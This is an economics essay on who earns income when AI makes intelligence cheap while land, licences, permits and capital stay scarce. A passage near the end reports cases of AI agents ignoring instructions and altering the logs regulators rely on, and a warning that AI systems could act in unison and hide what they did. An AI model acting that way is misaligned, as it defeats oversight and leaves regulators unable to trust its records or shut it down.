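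Yields rose steeply after 1940. American farms produced 210% more in 2023 than in 1948 on 28% less land, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, so output per unit of land rose about 4.3-fold. Farmers used 109% more fertiliser, pesticide, energy, seed and other purchased inputs, but 76% less labour, and their total use of inputs grew by only about 9%. Better seeds, breeds, machines and methods account for nearly all the remaining growth in output. The agricultural economist T. W. Schultz had pointed out land's declining role decades earlier, and Lewis credited him with showing that classical theory no longer described the real world.

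Farmers also gained access to more land. The British economist John Kay notes that the opening of North America and other territories reduced the value of farms in Britain and France. In Ricardo's terms, cheap shipping let Europeans import grain from good fields abroad instead of growing it on poor ones at home.

Urban land, by contrast, has become more expensive. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) uses house prices from 14 rich countries between 1870 and 2012. Prices adjusted for inflation showed no lasting rise until the mid-twentieth century, then rose strongly. Higher land prices explain about 80% of the increase since the Second World War, far more than construction costs do.

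Technology replaced farmland because people who buy bread don't care which field the wheat came from, or how large the field was. But someone who pays for a flat in central Utrecht wants to be near particular jobs, schools and friends. Higher crop yields don't create more homes near them, and when technology makes the city's residents richer, they have more money to bid against each other for the same locations.

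Better transport comes closest to replacing land. Railways, trams and cars brought more land within reach of city centres, which may help explain why house prices stayed flat for so long. AI could extend that reach further. If people could work or sleep in self-driving cars and accepted a 45-minute journey instead of a 30-minute one, the area within reach of a centre would grow 2.25-fold at the same speed. But more traffic would slow everyone down, and there would be no more land on the best streets. Taller buildings also provide more floor space on the same urban land, where the authorities allow them.

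### What natural resources earn today

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) finds that the world pays less than 5% of its income for oil, gas, coal, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, and paid about 3% in 2019. In societies that live mainly from agriculture, farmland alone can earn more than 20% of income. The world share has risen and fallen with fuel prices since 1970 but shows no trend, even though the population doubled and the stock of machines and buildings grew much faster than the use of any resource in the study.

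A flat share in those conditions suggests that the long-run elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is close to one. That is far above the short-run figure for fossil energy, and it makes it more plausible that intelligence can make up for scarce resources. But fifty years of ordinary growth can't show what would happen if the economy grew a thousandfold.

The 5% also leaves out urban land, the kind that became so expensive. Eden and Kuruc exclude it because people can create more of it by building on fields, and they read high city prices as a sign that people want to live near each other, not that natural land is scarce. Excluding it suits their question of whether a larger population would be poorer, but makes the figure an unreliable guide to what landowners earn, because a new suburb does not add to the land near an existing centre.

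### A fixed input in a fully automated economy

George's prediction has a modern counterpart in work on full automation, the state in which machines can do every task that people do at lower cost. Matthew Barnett makes the argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* with a standard production function:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, including AI workers that can do anything people can, K is machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. The wage is what one more worker adds to output:

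wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

If L and K both grow n-fold while W stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(a+b−1), which equals n^(−c). Since c is positive, the wage falls. Each worker has as many machines as before but less land.

The size of the fall depends on land's share. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, capital 35% and land 5%.

| What grows | Output | Wage | Income of landowners |
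|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour 1,000-fold | 63 | 0.06 | 63 |
| Labour and capital 1,000-fold | 708 | 0.71 | 708 |
| The same, and technology by 41% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| The same, and technology tenfold | 7,079 | 7.1 | 7,079 |

In this example, a shortage of machines lowers wages far more than a shortage of land. If AI workers multiply before factories and railways do, wages fall by 94%. Barnett thinks this could happen, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Once factories and railways catch up, the shortage of land leaves wages only 29% below their starting level, and a 41% improvement in technology is enough to restore them.

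At these shares, invention can postpone the fall in wages for a long time. If labour and capital both grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by about 1.3% a year to keep wages steady. Productivity in American business has grown about that fast since 1950, and AI would presumably speed up that growth.

Barnett argues that productivity can't grow forever because technology has physical limits. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding AI workers and machines would push wages down, with nothing to offset the decline. In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food because the workforce would shrink. An AI worker needs only energy and hardware, so competition could push wages below the cost of a person's food, while land became more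 valuable for computing than for farming.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. At land's present share of 5%, the 20-year figure must rest mainly on a shortage of machines. But the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is lower, land's share would rise as everything else multiplied, and land would start to hold down wages much earlier.

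Korinek and Suh (2024) add savers' decisions in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their basic model, wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain for people. They then introduce a fixed input, such as minerals, whose owners receive 10% of income. Each new machine earns a little less than the last because it has less of the fixed input to work with. Eventually a machine earns just enough to cover wear and the return that savers require, and the stock of machines stops growing.

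Automation continues, however, until there are too few machines to do all the tasks that machines could do. People do the rest and earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to that level after 25, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do. Human-only tasks therefore don't protect wages if a fixed input stops investment early enough.

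That simulation holds the general level of technology constant, which is a severe restriction. In another version of the model, without the fixed input, Korinek and Suh let automation speed up research, and wages then rise explosively along with output. They expect scarce inputs to eventually limit both production and research, but they did not model the two effects together. We therefore don't know how many years invention could keep wages rising.

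### Cheap goods do not always raise rents

On Advisor Perspectives, Tyler Cowen makes the simplest case for rising land rents, which is that more projects will need more land. One could similarly argue that consumers will spend less on things that AI makes cheap and so have more left to bid for land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that the argument about consumers holds only under certain conditions.

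Song's model has three goods. One is an automated good that keeps getting cheaper, one is in fixed supply, like land, and the third stands for all other resources, which people can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. In the simplest version, the total rent on the fixed good is:

rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

M is the total amount of other resources, q is the price of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy, so they spend qX on it. The remaining M − qX goes to ordinary consumption. The weights β and γ describe people's tastes, so people spend β on land for every γ they spend on ordinary consumption.

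Suppose M is 100, β equals γ, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so rent is 60. Its price then falls tenfold.

| Change in quantity bought | Spending on the automated good | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 40 | 60 |
| Fivefold | 20 | 80 |
| Tenfold | 40 | 60 |
| Twentyfold | 80 | 20 |

If people soon have all the automated tutoring and entertainment they want, they spend part of the savings on land and rents rise. If they keep finding new uses for these services, they spend more on them than before and rents fall. How demand responds to price also determined whether efficient software saved electricity or increased its use. In one of Song's simulations, the productivity of the automated sector rises 100,000-fold. The price of the good in fixed supply climbs from about 2.8 to 9.9 when people tire of the automated good quickly, and drops from about 3.8 to almost zero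 when they don't.

Spending on AI has been rising even as the price of a given task falls, which under Song's formula should hold rents down. But the model assumes that producers need no land to make the automated good, and data centres compete for sites with electric power. So Song's result does not refute Cowen's argument about projects. Rising spending on AI could leave households with less to spend on homes while making industrial sites more expensive.

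Song also examines when a fixed stock of compute keeps earning rent. In one version, chips are one input among several and people want only a fixed amount of AI output. As technology improves, producing that amount takes fewer resources, and in the simulation the rent on the chips falls from 64 to almost nothing. In the other version, the chips set a hard limit on output and people would still buy more, so the rent rises from 446 to 607. A fixed supply alone therefore does not keep an asset valuable. A data centre's grid connection likewise earns rent only while somebody wants more power than the grid can deliver.

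Dividing land ownership equally can make access to land more or less equal, depending on who holds the other purchasing power. With β equal to γ, each person's share of the land in use is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of all other purchasing power. Suppose one person has 80% of the other purchasing power and 20% of the land, and a second person has the reverse. Each uses half the land. If a reform then divides ownership equally, the first person's share of use rises to 65%, so access becomes less equal. If the first person had instead started with 80% of both, the same reform would cut their share of use from 80% to 65%. The second case is more realistic because wealthy people usually own more of everything, but landowners with little income are not rare.

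Giving money to poorer people doesn't necessarily make land cheaper either. Land prices rise if the recipients spend more of each extra euro on land than the people who funded the transfer would have.

All of Song's numbers are invented to illustrate the model, and the exact formula depends on a convenient description of people's tastes. The model also assumes competition, so that cost savings reach buyers. If a few AI companies kept prices high, they would collect money that might otherwise have gone to landowners. The model also assumes that the supply of the scarce good is fixed, although high rents normally encourage people to build upwards, drain marshes or move. Its central prediction is that rents move in the opposite direction to spending on automated goods, which economists could test by comparing cities or industries.

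### Which land would gain

Sites that already have a power connection and a building permit are gaining value, mainly because of the connection and permit rather than the land itself. Their owners could lose this advantage within a decade or two if grids expand and officials approve more sites.

Open land for solar panels, by contrast, is plentiful today but could become very scarce. Trammell notes that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A solar farm in a sunny region produces roughly one gigawatt-hour per hectare each year, so generating the 950 TWh that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030 would take about 9,500 square kilometres, or around 0.02% of the world's farmland. If data centres' electricity use then grew by 30% a year and panels did not improve, the solar farms would take up all the farmland in a little over thirty years.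 Trammell therefore expects the resource share of income to stay low for a long time, and to approach 100% only if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Prized places could gain value without producing anything. Trammell imagines the extremely rich bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. No invention could create a second one, and much of its appeal may be that others can't have it.

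Trammell thinks ordinary housing has the weakest prospects. A cheap house near Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and the very rich do not want it. Most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. If robots could build better houses cheaply, nobody would pay much for an old one. Trammell also expects being near other people to matter less. That is plausible where people live in a city mainly for its jobs, but less so where they stay for family, friends and schools. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so many households own the type of property least likely to benefit. Existing homes would keep more of their value in cities that block new building, since robots couldn't add competing houses there.

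## Can intelligence replace licences, approvals and legal standing?

Rules can make an input scarce even when nature supplies plenty of it. A dean named Herbert built a windmill at Bury St Edmunds in eastern England in 1191, a date given in the Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling*. Windmills were then a new source of energy, first mentioned in surviving texts from the 1180s. Samson, the abbot who governed the town, was furious when he heard about the mill, and the next morning he ordered carpenters to pull it down.

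Jocelin of Brakelond, one of Samson's monks, recorded the argument in a chronicle that Fordham University hosts in English translation. Herbert said that he could build on his own freehold, that nobody should deny a man the profit of the wind, and that he would grind only his own corn. Samson replied that not even the king could build anything within the monastery's jurisdiction without permission from the abbot and monks. He also stood to lose business, because the townspeople would take their corn to Herbert's mill instead of his. They were free men, so he could not lawfully stop them and could only forbid the mill. Herbert gave in and had it destroyed before the abbot's men arrived.

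Herbert had the site, the timber, the skill and the wind, but not Samson's permission. A better windmill would not have won it, and might have made Samson more determined to refuse, because it would have attracted more of his customers. Licences, approvals and legal standing are scarce in the same way. Skill can't produce them without the consent of the people who grant them, though those people can create more very quickly, as Samson could have done by agreeing.

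Many of these rules protect the public as well as incumbents' incomes. A licence gives patients information about a surgeon's competence that they can't easily get themselves. If a state issued twice as many licences without checking the applicants, it would not have twice as many competent surgeons.

### Professional licences and Utah's AI prescriptions

About 35 million Americans, or 21.6% of employed people, held a licence in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Some may not need it for their current job. The bureau defines a licence as a credential from a government agency that gives legal authority to do a job. Certificates come from private bodies and show that the holder has the knowledge or skill for it. AI systems can increasingly supply the knowledge a job requires, but they cannot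 give anyone the legal authority to do it.

Licences are most common in work that is largely thinking. Among healthcare practitioners, 71.3% hold one, as do 59.8% of people in legal occupations, compared with 8.6% in factory production. Computing is an exception, since only 6.4% hold a licence, so AI can take over most programming without a licensing board's approval.

Utah has started to test relaxing the rule. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for a particular company, provided the agency that regulates the profession also signs. A pilot that began in October 2025 let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a doctor had written. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI began issuing new prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and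 gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages:

| Stage | What physicians check | Condition for moving on |
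|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy | They agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, and it never misses a rule that should have stopped it |
| Next 400 patients | Weekly review after the AI has sent the prescriptions | Regulators' approval |
| After that | At least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every reported adverse event | – |

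The patient numbers come from HealthDay. A severe adverse event would put the company back to full review by physicians.

The AI has no licence, so every prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is legally the prescriber. Physicians must make 2,000 checks per 1,000 prescriptions in the first stage, but only about 100 in the last, if one physician looks at each sampled case. The software therefore still needs a physician's licence, but it lets that licence cover many more prescriptions.

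Nolla also needs its agreement with Utah, which is harder to replace than any one physician. Many doctors could lend it a licence, which limits what each can charge. The agreement covers one company and one product, lasts a year with at most two one-year extensions, and gives the company no property right. Utah can end it at any time for any reason. Competition would pass most of the savings on to patients if the state approved many such companies, but if it approved only a few, they could eventually raise prices towards what a dermatologist charges and keep the savings as rent.

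The medical profession has lost some control over prescribing but still has influence. Utah's Medical Licensing Board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its pilot started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required of doctors. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company has tested its system on more than 10,000 cases. Doctors and Nolla both have a financial interest in the outcome, so the pilot's audited results will be better evidence than either claim.

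State officials say they are trying this because of worker shortages, long waits and high prices. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, described his department as "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time". Delaware has moved in the other direction. Since April 2026, its law has barred any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a physician or nurse, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a ban would not by itself rule out Utah's arrangement, because a person holds the licence there.

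### Property and legal standing for AI agents

Owning property, signing contracts and suing all require legal standing, which people and companies have and AI systems do not. Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in its statutes, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's lower house passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2.

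A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Its sponsor wants people to remain liable for any harm. A Missouri senator proposed similar limits, and the state's chamber of commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and drive away investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The Regulatory Review objects that such laws permanently settle a question on which research is still producing new evidence.

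Laws that deny AI personhood have little effect on what AI does for its owners. A company can open a bank account, buy a warehouse and let software manage both. Utah denied AI personhood a year before it let an AI system renew prescriptions. But these laws do ensure that the warehouse and its income belong to a person or a company. An AI agent with no human or corporate backer would have to persuade somebody to hold property for it, and would have no legal remedy if that person kept the property for themselves.

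A draft bill in Delaware would create the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would run without directors or employees. The company could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, as Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the software firm Norm Ai explained in Fortune (2026). Its single "member", a person or another entity, would provide its capital and would not be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or too little capital. The member would resemble a shareholder, so someone other than the AI would still own the business.

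Such companies would begin in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which officials suspend some rules for selected firms. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would set up a committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice. An applicant would pay a fee, prove it had enough capital and list every rule it wanted to be exempt from. The committee would normally decide within 30 days, or 60 if it needed more time, and could not grant an exemption that the responsible agency opposed. Courts could not review its decisions under the state's administrative procedure law. AI could write the whole application in an afternoon, but a rejected applicant would have few ways to contest the decision, even with good arguments.

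Critics doubt that anyone needs this kind of company. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Delaware's secretary of state says the aim is to define where liability falls. Supporters also warn that AI-run businesses will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of American regulators. As an example of the critics' concern, a company with $1 million in capital might cause $10 million of damage. If $1 million counted as enough capital for its business, its victims would bear most of the loss, while the member kept any profits already paid out.

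Delaware also has a financial interest. Companies registered there provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing some of them away, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Unlike Herbert, who had no other abbot to ask about his windmill, a company can choose where to register. This competition makes legal standing less scarce, but it also rewards whichever state scrutinises companies least. The bill cannot advance before the legislature returns in January 2027.

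### Permission to release a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The company still had the chips, electricity and finished software it needed to serve them.

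Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that might let criminals use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had found it and the company's chief executive passed the information on. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

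The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department used its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export something. But the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to nearly all foreigners. It is also unclear whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the release of technology such as source code, and that users never see the model's code or trained parameters. The department could answer that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it vast numbers of questions. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

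Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", including major American firms and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing these and future models, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). After talks with officials, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but said he did not like the government picking customers.

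People disagree about whether the United States now has a licensing system for AI models. An executive order signed earlier in June established a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary approval system in practice and treated the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary in name only. Their agreement is more telling because the two organisations usually disagree about regulation.

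Both positions are partly right. No published rule requires developers to get approval, and a court might well have rejected the reasoning behind the June order. But any developer that saw Anthropic lose two products in one evening has a strong reason to ask officials first.

This informal system may be harder for a newcomer to deal with than a formal licence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. AI can compare an application with published criteria and fill in whatever is missing. When the criteria are secret, a developer learns what officials want mainly by talking to them, which favours companies that already have people in Washington. Officials have some reasons for discretion, since published security tests could help attackers and a dangerous flaw may not leave time for a hearing, but these reasons apply better to emergency orders than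 to routine reviews of new models.

### What happens when everyone can apply

AI makes it much cheaper to produce the documents that permission requires. It can draft an application, check it against the rules, find precedents and prepare an appeal. This helps people who could not afford a lawyer far more than those who already employed several. But what applicants gain also depends on how many cases the office can examine and how many permits it may issue. Suppose that every application to a planning office is sound:

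| Situation | Applications a year | Office can examine | Permits it may issue | Applicants who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,200 | 1,000 | No limit | 83% |
| Applicants use AI | 6,000 | 1,000 | No limit | 17% |
| The office uses it too | 6,000 | 6,000 | No limit | 100% |
| The same, with a fixed number of permits | 6,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 8% |

In the third case, cheap intelligence raises the number of permits sixfold, because the only shortage was of time to read applications. In the fourth, which includes the grid connection in Utrecht, it changes who gets a permit but not how many people do. In the second and fourth cases, the office has to choose between equally good applications by something other than quality, such as arrival time, money or reputation.

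The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited lead researchers to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after one of them submitted more than 40 in a single round. It suspected that AI had written some of the applications in such large batches. The cap is the same for famous professors and beginners. The Texas rules for grid requests, by contrast, favour applicants who can afford upgrades and a site, and the June list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 rationed access by reputation. A flood of applications therefore does not always favour insiders, but officials under pressure will often find it easiest to pick applicants they know.

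When a clerk arrived with letters asking for a paid church post, Abbot Samson took seven papal letters from his desk, each asking for a post for somebody else, and told the clerk to wait his turn. A papal letter presumably influenced Samson more when he had no others.

In the courts, people who have had no legal help should gain the most. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that fewer than one in ten defendants in American debt cases had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. Courts decided more than 70% of these cases by default, which usually means the defendant never responded. A free tool that drafted a reply could change many of those outcomes. But the number of such suits more than doubled between 1993 and 2013, to about 4 million a year, and software that writes claims would let debt collectors file even more. Whether defendants benefited overall would depend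 on how many used the tool, since a collector needs only one system for all its cases.

AI can also help people oppose planning applications. In 2025, the Guardian reported on a British service called Objector that used AI to write objections for £45. AI could help every neighbour fight the permit application it prepared for the Utrecht founder. Where officials must answer each objection, AI-written applications and objections could make decisions slower than before.

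Strong documents on both sides may also fail to settle a dispute. Samson and the archbishop of Canterbury both claimed the right to try three murderers from the village of Eleigh. When they read out their charters before Henry II, the king found that the charters were equally old and came from the same earlier king, but contradicted each other. He said he did not know what to say, and later walked out. Jocelin wrote that the case was still undecided. Samson had already sent about eighty armed men to seize and imprison the three without waiting for a ruling. After the archbishop complained, the king's chief justice ordered the three to give sureties that they would stand trial in the proper court, but nobody settled which court that was. *Jocelin of Brakelond and the power of Abbot Samson* (Gerrard, 2014) traces the abbot's success against his opponents to his use of documents and his access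 to the royal court. AI makes documents like his cheap to produce, but it does much less to help people gain that kind of access.

Access matters even more in lobbying. AI can give a small charity the policy analysis that once required a staff of researchers, and it can help legislators' assistants read what the charity sends. But better analysis would not have given an outsider the access that influenced the June executive order. The president had already invited technology executives to a signing ceremony when phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders reportedly stopped it a few hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Twelve days later, he signed a version that gave the government less time with each model before release.

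### Who carries out the rules

A refusal has force only if people expect somebody to enforce it. Herbert destroyed his own windmill because he believed the carpenters were coming. Knights who gathered for a tournament near the town ignored Samson's ban, and he could not stop them. On another occasion, he locked 24 armed young nobles inside the town. They spent the day drinking and shouting outside his rooms, then broke the bars of the gates and left. When he excommunicated them, many came back to make amends because they feared for their souls.

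The Commerce Department needed only a letter to withdraw Fable and Mythos, because Anthropic's managers, offices and bank accounts were subject to American law and the company could switch the models off itself. The department could not have used a letter to recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Most rules take far more labour to enforce. Inspectors visit building sites, clerks check licences and police remove people who refuse to leave. Any of them can work slowly, leak a document or refuse to take part, which limits what a government can do without broad cooperation. AI could weaken that limit. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that an AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, and that such systems could act in unison and hide what they had done. A planning authority with enough inspectors for only a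 tenth of its building sites might use AI to check all of them from aerial photographs. That would make safety rules more effective, but it would also make unjust rules harder to escape.

The government would then need fewer officials but depend more on whoever ran the software and the data centres. If it rented its AI from private companies, it would partly depend on those companies to enforce rules against them. Carpenters or robots would still have to do the physical work.

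Delaware's draft bill would require applicants to swear that they could shut down their AI agent if the committee revoked their admission, and the agent would have to keep a log for officials to inspect. Fasken notes recent reports of AI agents that ignored instructions and altered such logs, and asks how regulators could trust evidence that the agent can influence. If an AI-run company kept trading after the committee told it to stop, the state would have to find the people who controlled its servers and bank account and get them to cut it off.

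## Who earns the income when intelligence is cheap and other inputs are scarce?

Once the Utrecht founder has a permit and a connected site, she and the site's owner still have to divide what the factory earns. Suppose it earns €1 million a year beyond its other costs, which we count as 1, and needs one site and one person who can run it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a sum. Imagine that everyone involved arrives one at a time, in random order. The person whose arrival makes the project possible is credited with the whole sum. Each person's share, called the Shapley value, is their average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

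With one owner and one founder, whoever arrives second completes the project, so each gets half. Suppose AI advice makes eight more people just as capable of running the factory, so there are nine founders. The owner completes the project unless he arrives first, which has a 1 in 10 chance, so he gets 0.9. A particular founder completes it only if the owner arrives first and she arrives second, which has a 1 in 90 chance, so she gets about 0.01.

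| Sites | Capable founders | Each owner gets | Each founder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The factory with nine possible founders earns no more than the factory with one, but its owner's income is 80% higher, at 0.9, even though he does nothing new. If there are nine sites and only one founder, the founder gets the 0.9 instead. How cheap intelligence affects site owners therefore depends on whether it adds more founders or more sites.

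The last row covers nine factories, each worth 1, and one more founder than there are sites. The Shapley value still gives founders a good share, but real competition could push their income down to what they could earn elsewhere, because the founder without a site would offer to work for less and someone would undercut her in turn. In practice, sites differ and banks trust some founders more than others, so founders would probably earn something between these two amounts.

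### Inventors and the owners of what they need

David Teece made a related argument about inventors in his 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation". An inventor usually needs factories, distributors and service staff, which Teece called complementary assets. If rivals can copy the invention but cannot easily obtain those assets, most of the profit goes to the assets' owners. One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to market in the early 1970s. American hospitals needed training and maintenance, which General Electric could provide more easily than EMI, and EMI left the business within about eight years of the scanner's launch.

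Trammell notes that most of the growth railways made possible similarly went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, not to railway engineers or owners.

AI companies resemble the nine founders when several of them sell models that do a job equally well. This competition helps explain the price falls that Roodman and Bye measured. Chip owners, by contrast, could charge higher rents for most of 2026. Information-technology companies earned about 30% of S&P 500 profits over the past year, up from less than 20% before the pandemic, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Jason Draho of UBS told the newspaper that Nvidia and similar companies could face more competition, which would make such profits harder to earn. An AI company can protect its profits by acquiring something its rivals lack, such as chips, loyal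 customers or regulatory approval.

### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

Bargaining determines who gains from a single project, but over generations, income also depends on who saves and what their savings earn. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars or other shocks interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future with advanced AI and robots.

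They explain the past by arguing that capital and labour were complements. A worker with two hammers gains little from a third, so each additional hammer earns its owner less, while the abundance of hammers makes workers more valuable. The production function used earlier for intelligence and a scarce input shows how much this matters. Suppose capital and labour each start with half of income, and capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

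| Elasticity between capital and labour | Output | Capital's share | Income of capital | Wages | Yearly return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9% | 0.17 | 1.65 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 76% | 3.29 | 1.04 | 33% |

If owners save until they have ten times as much capital, their income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, they earn a third of what they did before, and the benefit of their saving goes to workers. With an elasticity of 2, their income rises more than sixfold. Wages also double, so a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay.

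Trammell and Patel give several reasons to think past economies were closer to the 0.5 case. Capital's share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital has grown enormously. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests labour was the input holding production back.

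Piketty's main evidence on the other side is that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-twentieth century, yet capital's share of income fell. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite a calculation by Matthew Rognlie in which the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and adjusted for wear and changing prices.

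### What full automation would change

If robots and computers could do every job, adding machines would no longer require more workers to operate them. Saving by the rich would therefore stop lowering returns on capital and raising wages. Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to eventually go to the owners of capital, so the distribution of income would resemble the distribution of wealth.

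Wealth is much more concentrated than income. Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Shares in public companies, which Trammell and Patel expect to benefit more than ordinary homes, are even more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%.

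Inequality would settle at a high level if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. It would keep growing if some people saved a larger fraction than others. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year on it, but one reinvests 80% of that income and the other 40%. After 50 years, the first family is 6.6 times as rich as the second. If the first family also earned 12%, it would be nearly 14 times as rich.

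Larger investors often earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into fast-growing young companies that do not yet sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets. A small investor can't easily judge what a secret technology is worth, and publishing the details would make it less valuable.

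Today, a founder with little money can still overtake an old fortune by building one of these companies. If AI systems founded the companies instead, the founder's income would also go to the systems' owners. But AI could help small investors by making companies easier to value or by pooling many small savings into one large fund. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap in returns but probably wouldn't close it.

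Bond and Kremens (2023) study how unequal obstacles to saving and investing affect the distribution of income as automation nears completion, according to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026). Such obstacles matter more when people can no longer live on wages. Suppose two people each save €5,000 a year for 30 years. One has only a bank account that pays 2%, while the other can invest at 8%. At the end, the first can withdraw about €4,000 a year without reducing the savings, and the second about €45,000. A poor family could therefore save as diligently as a rich one and still have much less income if it could not buy the same investments.

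*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* adds that people save different fractions of wages and profits, so when automation shifts income from wages to profits, it changes how much money is available to build more machines. That amount rises if owners save a larger share of their income than workers do.

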